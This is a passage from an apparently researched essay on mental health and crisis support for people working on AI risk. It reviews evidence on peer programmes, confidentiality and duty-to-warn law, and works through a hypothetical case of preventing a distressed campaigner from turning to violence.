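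*Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 218 participants from 2023 to 2025. In each year's program, participants' average score on a depression scale from 0 to 24 fell by about two points, for example from 8.6 to 6.2 in 2025. Anxiety scores also fell, but the change was statistically clear only in 2025. Average attendance was between 80% and 90%, compared with 51% in a version with less guidance. This suggests that a human leader helps people keep coming, but participants chose which version to join, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

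The CBT Lab's results had no untreated comparison group. People tend to join such programmes when they feel bad, and some would have improved anyway. Harvey Whiteford and colleagues estimated in 2013 that 23% of adults with untreated major depression recover within three months. Rethink Wellbeing acknowledges that its results don't establish cause and effect, but adds that they look about as large as those of similar programmes in randomised trials. This comparison favours the CBT Lab, because its before-and-after results include the improvement that happens without treatment, which controlled trials subtract.

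Rethink Wellbeing's staff also estimate that participants gain four to eight productive hours a week. The higher figure is close to an early result from 42 people who completed a standard work questionnaire before and after the programme. Their average working week rose from 23 hours to 28, and they said that mental health problems impaired their work 13% less. The staff counted 13% of 28 hours as another 3.6 hours, for a total gain of 8.6 hours, or 37% of the original 23.

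A reader called this figure "suspiciously high", with some reason. The staff got part of it by converting participants' feelings about their productivity into hours. The low starting figure of 23 hours suggests that many participants were students or worked part-time, so a full-time researcher might not be able to add five more. Working longer also may not help people who already can't stop thinking about work.

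The groups are also unsuitable for emergencies. MedPath's *Online self help program ambitious altruists*, a copy of a trial registration, lists acute crisis among the grounds for exclusion. This rule is sensible for volunteers, but it leaves out the people who matter most to the argument that support prevents violence.

### The community health team

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, has a community health team that deals with conflicts and misconduct. According to the Centre's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team doesn't provide mental health services but can sometimes advise people on finding care for a member in crisis.

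Its casework is more relevant to violence. *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) summarises all 19 cases of interpersonal harm that the team handled in about a year. In one, the team banned a person from its events after reports that they had deliberately put another community member in physical danger and sent threatening messages. In another, local organisers wanted to know whether and how to readmit a former member who had committed a serious crime while mentally ill. Wise commented on their plan and asked what warning signs had preceded the crime.

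Few people in the community have as much experience of such decisions as the team does. But it works mainly with effective altruists, so it might never hear about a stranger on PauseAI's chat server. It also hasn't published any measure of how people fared afterwards.

### Why few people seem to come

One coach in the effective altruism movement is puzzled that so few people ask for help. Outside conferences, the coach has had perhaps a dozen enquiries from people in the movement in almost five years, and fewer than half led to coaching. Yet the Navigator's directory lists 80 providers, and 122 people belong to an online channel for coaches and therapists.

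Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead thinks many people haven't heard of its programme, because it advertises mostly on forums and chat channels. Rethink Wellbeing (2026) also reports that many effective altruists are averse to looking after themselves. Others expect ridicule, or don't want to spend an hour explaining AI before they can discuss how they feel. One person who used the directories to look for a therapist didn't find them especially helpful.

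The coach may also get few enquiries because many providers compete for the same clients. If a fifth of the 1,100 full-time staff in AI safety looked for a new therapist or coach each year, and were split evenly among 80 providers, each provider would get fewer than three clients. That is close to the coach's two or three enquiries a year. But the wider movement is much larger than 1,100 people, so competition can't fully explain the low number.

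The CBT Lab has drawn far more people than the coach has. This may be partly because an organisation can reach more people than one coach can, and partly because the Lab's participants didn't have to choose among dozens of strangers who might charge $100 to $200 an hour. If having to choose puts people off, someone worried about a friend may do more good by arranging a first appointment than by sending a link to a directory.

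### Paying for more

Funders have supported this work before. The Navigator received a grant in 2021 from a fund for effective altruism projects. Rethink Wellbeing has received money from the Mental Health Funding Circle and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* estimated that 150 paying participants could cover the programme's running costs in 2025, but the programme is now free and depends on grants.

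Coefficient Giving also has an open call for projects that help people address the risks of advanced AI. Its average grant is around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* proposes the same amount for a basic set of services, so one average grant could pay for all of them. The call covers "any type of project" that builds capacity, but an applicant would have to persuade the foundation that therapy qualifies.

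The same money would not pay for a 24-hour telephone line. Staffing a single phone for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five full-time people, allowing for holidays and illness, and their salaries alone would probably exceed $300,000. Public crisis lines are already open at night, so the community could instead spend its money on a few people who arrange care during the day and check that it has started.

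### People whom the services miss

Someone known only through a chat server is especially hard to help, because moderators may have a username but no real name, phone number or country. PauseAI invites people who sign up to volunteer to a one-on-one call, which would be a good time to tell them whom to contact if they are struggling, but someone who only posts on the server may never have that call.

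Someone who has just been expelled from a group may be in even more danger, and no existing service has a specific role in the days that follow. People who live far from the community's centres may already have little company. One forum user, who suggested sports leagues for AI safety workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, found it "crazymaking" to think about AI risk anywhere else because hardly anyone nearby understood.

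Staff at AI companies have colleagues who understand, but they may be unsure whether a confidentiality agreement lets them describe an unreleased model even to a therapist. Companies could give that permission in writing. Someone from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people with similar jobs at rival firms discussed technical problems without sharing secrets. The meetings weren't meant as emotional support, but they made this person feel less alone with the problems. AI companies could hold similar meetings, which might attract staff who would never join a support group.

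Fear for one's reputation is a problem for all these groups. In a small field, the person offering help may later review a grant application. To reassure people, the community health team gives the invented example of Gloria, who tells the team in confidence that mental health problems made her leave several jobs abruptly. When she later applies to work at the Centre, the team says nothing to the hiring manager. That is a good rule, but a stranger has to take it on trust. Airline pilots in a similar position often hide symptoms from the doctors who decide whether they can fly.

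### "Time to act"

Suppose a volunteer posts on a campaign's chat server that talking has failed and it is time to act. Most people who write this probably mean a protest. Daniel Moreno-Gama used similar words in December 2025, and a moderator gave him a warning.

The moderator may be asleep, or may ban Robin and delete the post, which would end the conversation and could destroy evidence. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that a moderator began removing the suspect's messages after the attack, as moderators normally do when they ban someone, until the group realised that investigators might need them. Robin's moderator could instead save a copy and ask her privately what she has in mind and whether she is all right. If a server had 200 such posts a year, handling them at fifteen minutes each would take 50 hours.

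Robin answers that she has no plan, but she has hardly slept for two weeks and has stopped going to lectures. The moderator asks if a trained peer may call her, because she would probably ignore a link. The peer should not be someone who decides who gets a fellowship. The peer first explains what he can't keep private, then asks plainly whether she is thinking of killing herself or hurting anyone. She says no, but adds that one AI executive deserves whatever happens to him.

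The peer isn't qualified to judge how serious that is, so he tries to get her to a clinician that week. The first therapist he finds has a six-week waiting list. The second practises in California and can't treat her in Ohio, because American therapists generally need a licence in the patient's state. A peer-led therapy group might turn her away as too unwell. Even if she gets an appointment, she may mention only her insomnia. With her agreement, the peer can tell the clinician about the post and the remark, and keep calling her until treatment begins.

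Now suppose Robin tells the peer she intends to attack the executive and has gone to look at his house. The peer should call the police immediately and warn the executive's company, without waiting for the clinician. But the police may not know where she lives, or may do nothing, as apparently happened when members of Stop AI first called about Sam Kirchner. A vague worry can also grow into a report of a massacre as people pass it on. The peer can reduce these risks by giving Robin's exact words, saying what he doesn't know, and asking who will follow up. He should also mention her distress and ask for officers trained in mental health crises, because a clumsy visit could put her in danger.

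For Robin to get care, a moderator must notice her post, a peer must reach her, and a clinician must see her. If each of these three steps succeeds 80% of the time, about half the people who write such posts will see a clinician (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). If each helper stays involved until the next one confirms contact, and this raises each step's success rate to 95%, about 86% will.

### When a helper has to warn someone

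California's rule on when a therapist must warn others grew out of a failed handover. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar, thought he was rational and let him go, and the psychologist's superior ordered that no further action be taken. Poddar stopped going to therapy. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

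Her parents sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. State law later narrowed this duty to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. In 2004 an appeals court held that a threat can count even if the therapist hears about it from a close relative of the patient.

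Under this rule, Robin's remark that an executive deserves whatever happens to him would probably not create a duty to warn, but her later statement would. A threat against "AI developers" in general is harder to classify, because it may not identify anyone. The rule doesn't cover moderators or peers, who can warn anyone they like but can't promise that a court will never make them reveal what they heard.

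Requiring therapists to warn others about dangerous patients may lead to more violence. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they introduced duties to warn, and found that mandatory duties were followed by about 5% more homicides. Patients may have avoided talking about violence, or therapists may have avoided patients who did. This is one study of whole states, and other changes could have affected the result. But it is a reason to break confidentiality only for a real danger, not for every bleak remark.

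The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) takes roughly this approach. The team may warn people or notify the authorities if somebody is in serious danger, and had done so once since 2015. It encourages people to ask about confidentiality before sharing anything sensitive. A peer could say, "I'll keep this private unless I think someone could be badly hurt, and then I'll get help."

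### Excluding someone without losing touch

A group can stay in contact with a violent member after expelling him, as Stop AI did with Kirchner until the evening before he disappeared. But the public statement that Techdirt reproduced describes no plan for who would check on him overnight or what they would do if he stopped answering.

Another group could divide the work. Its leaders would tell the expelled man in writing which meetings he can no longer attend, which accounts and funds he can no longer use, and when they will review the decision. Somebody he trusts, who is neither the victim nor one of the people who expelled him, would then call him every day. At twenty minutes a day, the calls would take ten hours a month. The victim would know about them but wouldn't have to take part. The caller would need a second person to talk to, and shouldn't visit the expelled man alone if he might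 be violent.

Some evidence suggests that contact helps. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom studied 843 people who had been hospitalized because they were depressed or suicidal and had then refused further care. They randomly chose some to receive short, friendly letters for five years, and reported in 2001 that fewer people in this group died by suicide during the first two years. Later trials of similar messages have had mixed results.

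Grant Duwe ran a trial with 100 men leaving prison in Minnesota after sexual offences. Half were randomly assigned to small circles of volunteers who met them regularly, helped them with daily life and held them to account. Duwe reported in 2018 that the men with volunteers were rearrested less often than the others, including for new sexual offences. Expelled campaigners are very different from these men, but the trial shows that volunteers can support someone without excusing what he did.

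Wise warns against turning the effective altruism community into a "rehabilitation space", and a small protest group has even less capacity to be one. But the group can call the person every day without letting them back in, and a family member or an outside charity can take over after the first weeks.

Staying on good terms with someone is harder when he doesn't know what he did wrong. Wise describes "Steve", a composite of several real people. The team barred him from conferences but didn't tell him the details of the accusations because his accusers feared retaliation. One reader objected that Wise had played down the harm of acting on one-sided accounts. In Kirchner's case, everyone involved knew about the alleged act, so his group could at least be open about its reasons.

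### Who should provide the care

Well-meaning amateurs may miss a serious illness or make it worse, but lay helpers can do good work if somebody trains and supervises them. In Zimbabwe, Dixon Chibanda and colleagues trained lay health workers to teach problem-solving to people with depression and anxiety. In a randomised trial of 573 patients, reported in 2016, 14% of those who saw the lay workers had symptoms of depression after six months, compared with 50% of the control group. The researchers excluded people with psychosis or clear suicidal intent, so peers in the AI safety community should refer such people to clinicians.

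A leader who runs the support service may also learn things about a critic, an employee or a rival. The community health team asks its members to hand over any case that involves a close friend, a housemate or a former partner. If a complaint concerns a senior figure or a major funder, the team may seek an outside opinion. These steps protect people less well than an independent service would, because the team still works for the organisation that such a complaint might embarrass. A funder could pay an outside clinic directly and receive only the number of people it treated.

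Mental health care can also be used to silence people. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with mental illness and confined them in hospitals. No AI company is accused of anything like that, but an employee who says the company's product could kill everyone might reasonably be suspicious if a manager responds by recommending therapy. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* asks organisations to help staff "anti-catastrophise", meaning to put unlikely dangers in proportion. That could calm a newcomer who worries about every scenario at once, but a manager could also use it to dismiss a true warning.

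Companies can guard against this by handling an employee's warning separately from their distress. Someone with technical knowledge investigates the safety concern and replies to it, whether or not the employee wants therapy. The therapist doesn't report to the company and doesn't try to talk the patient out of resigning or protesting. An employee who is sleeping better may still resign, and that shouldn't count as a failure of the service.
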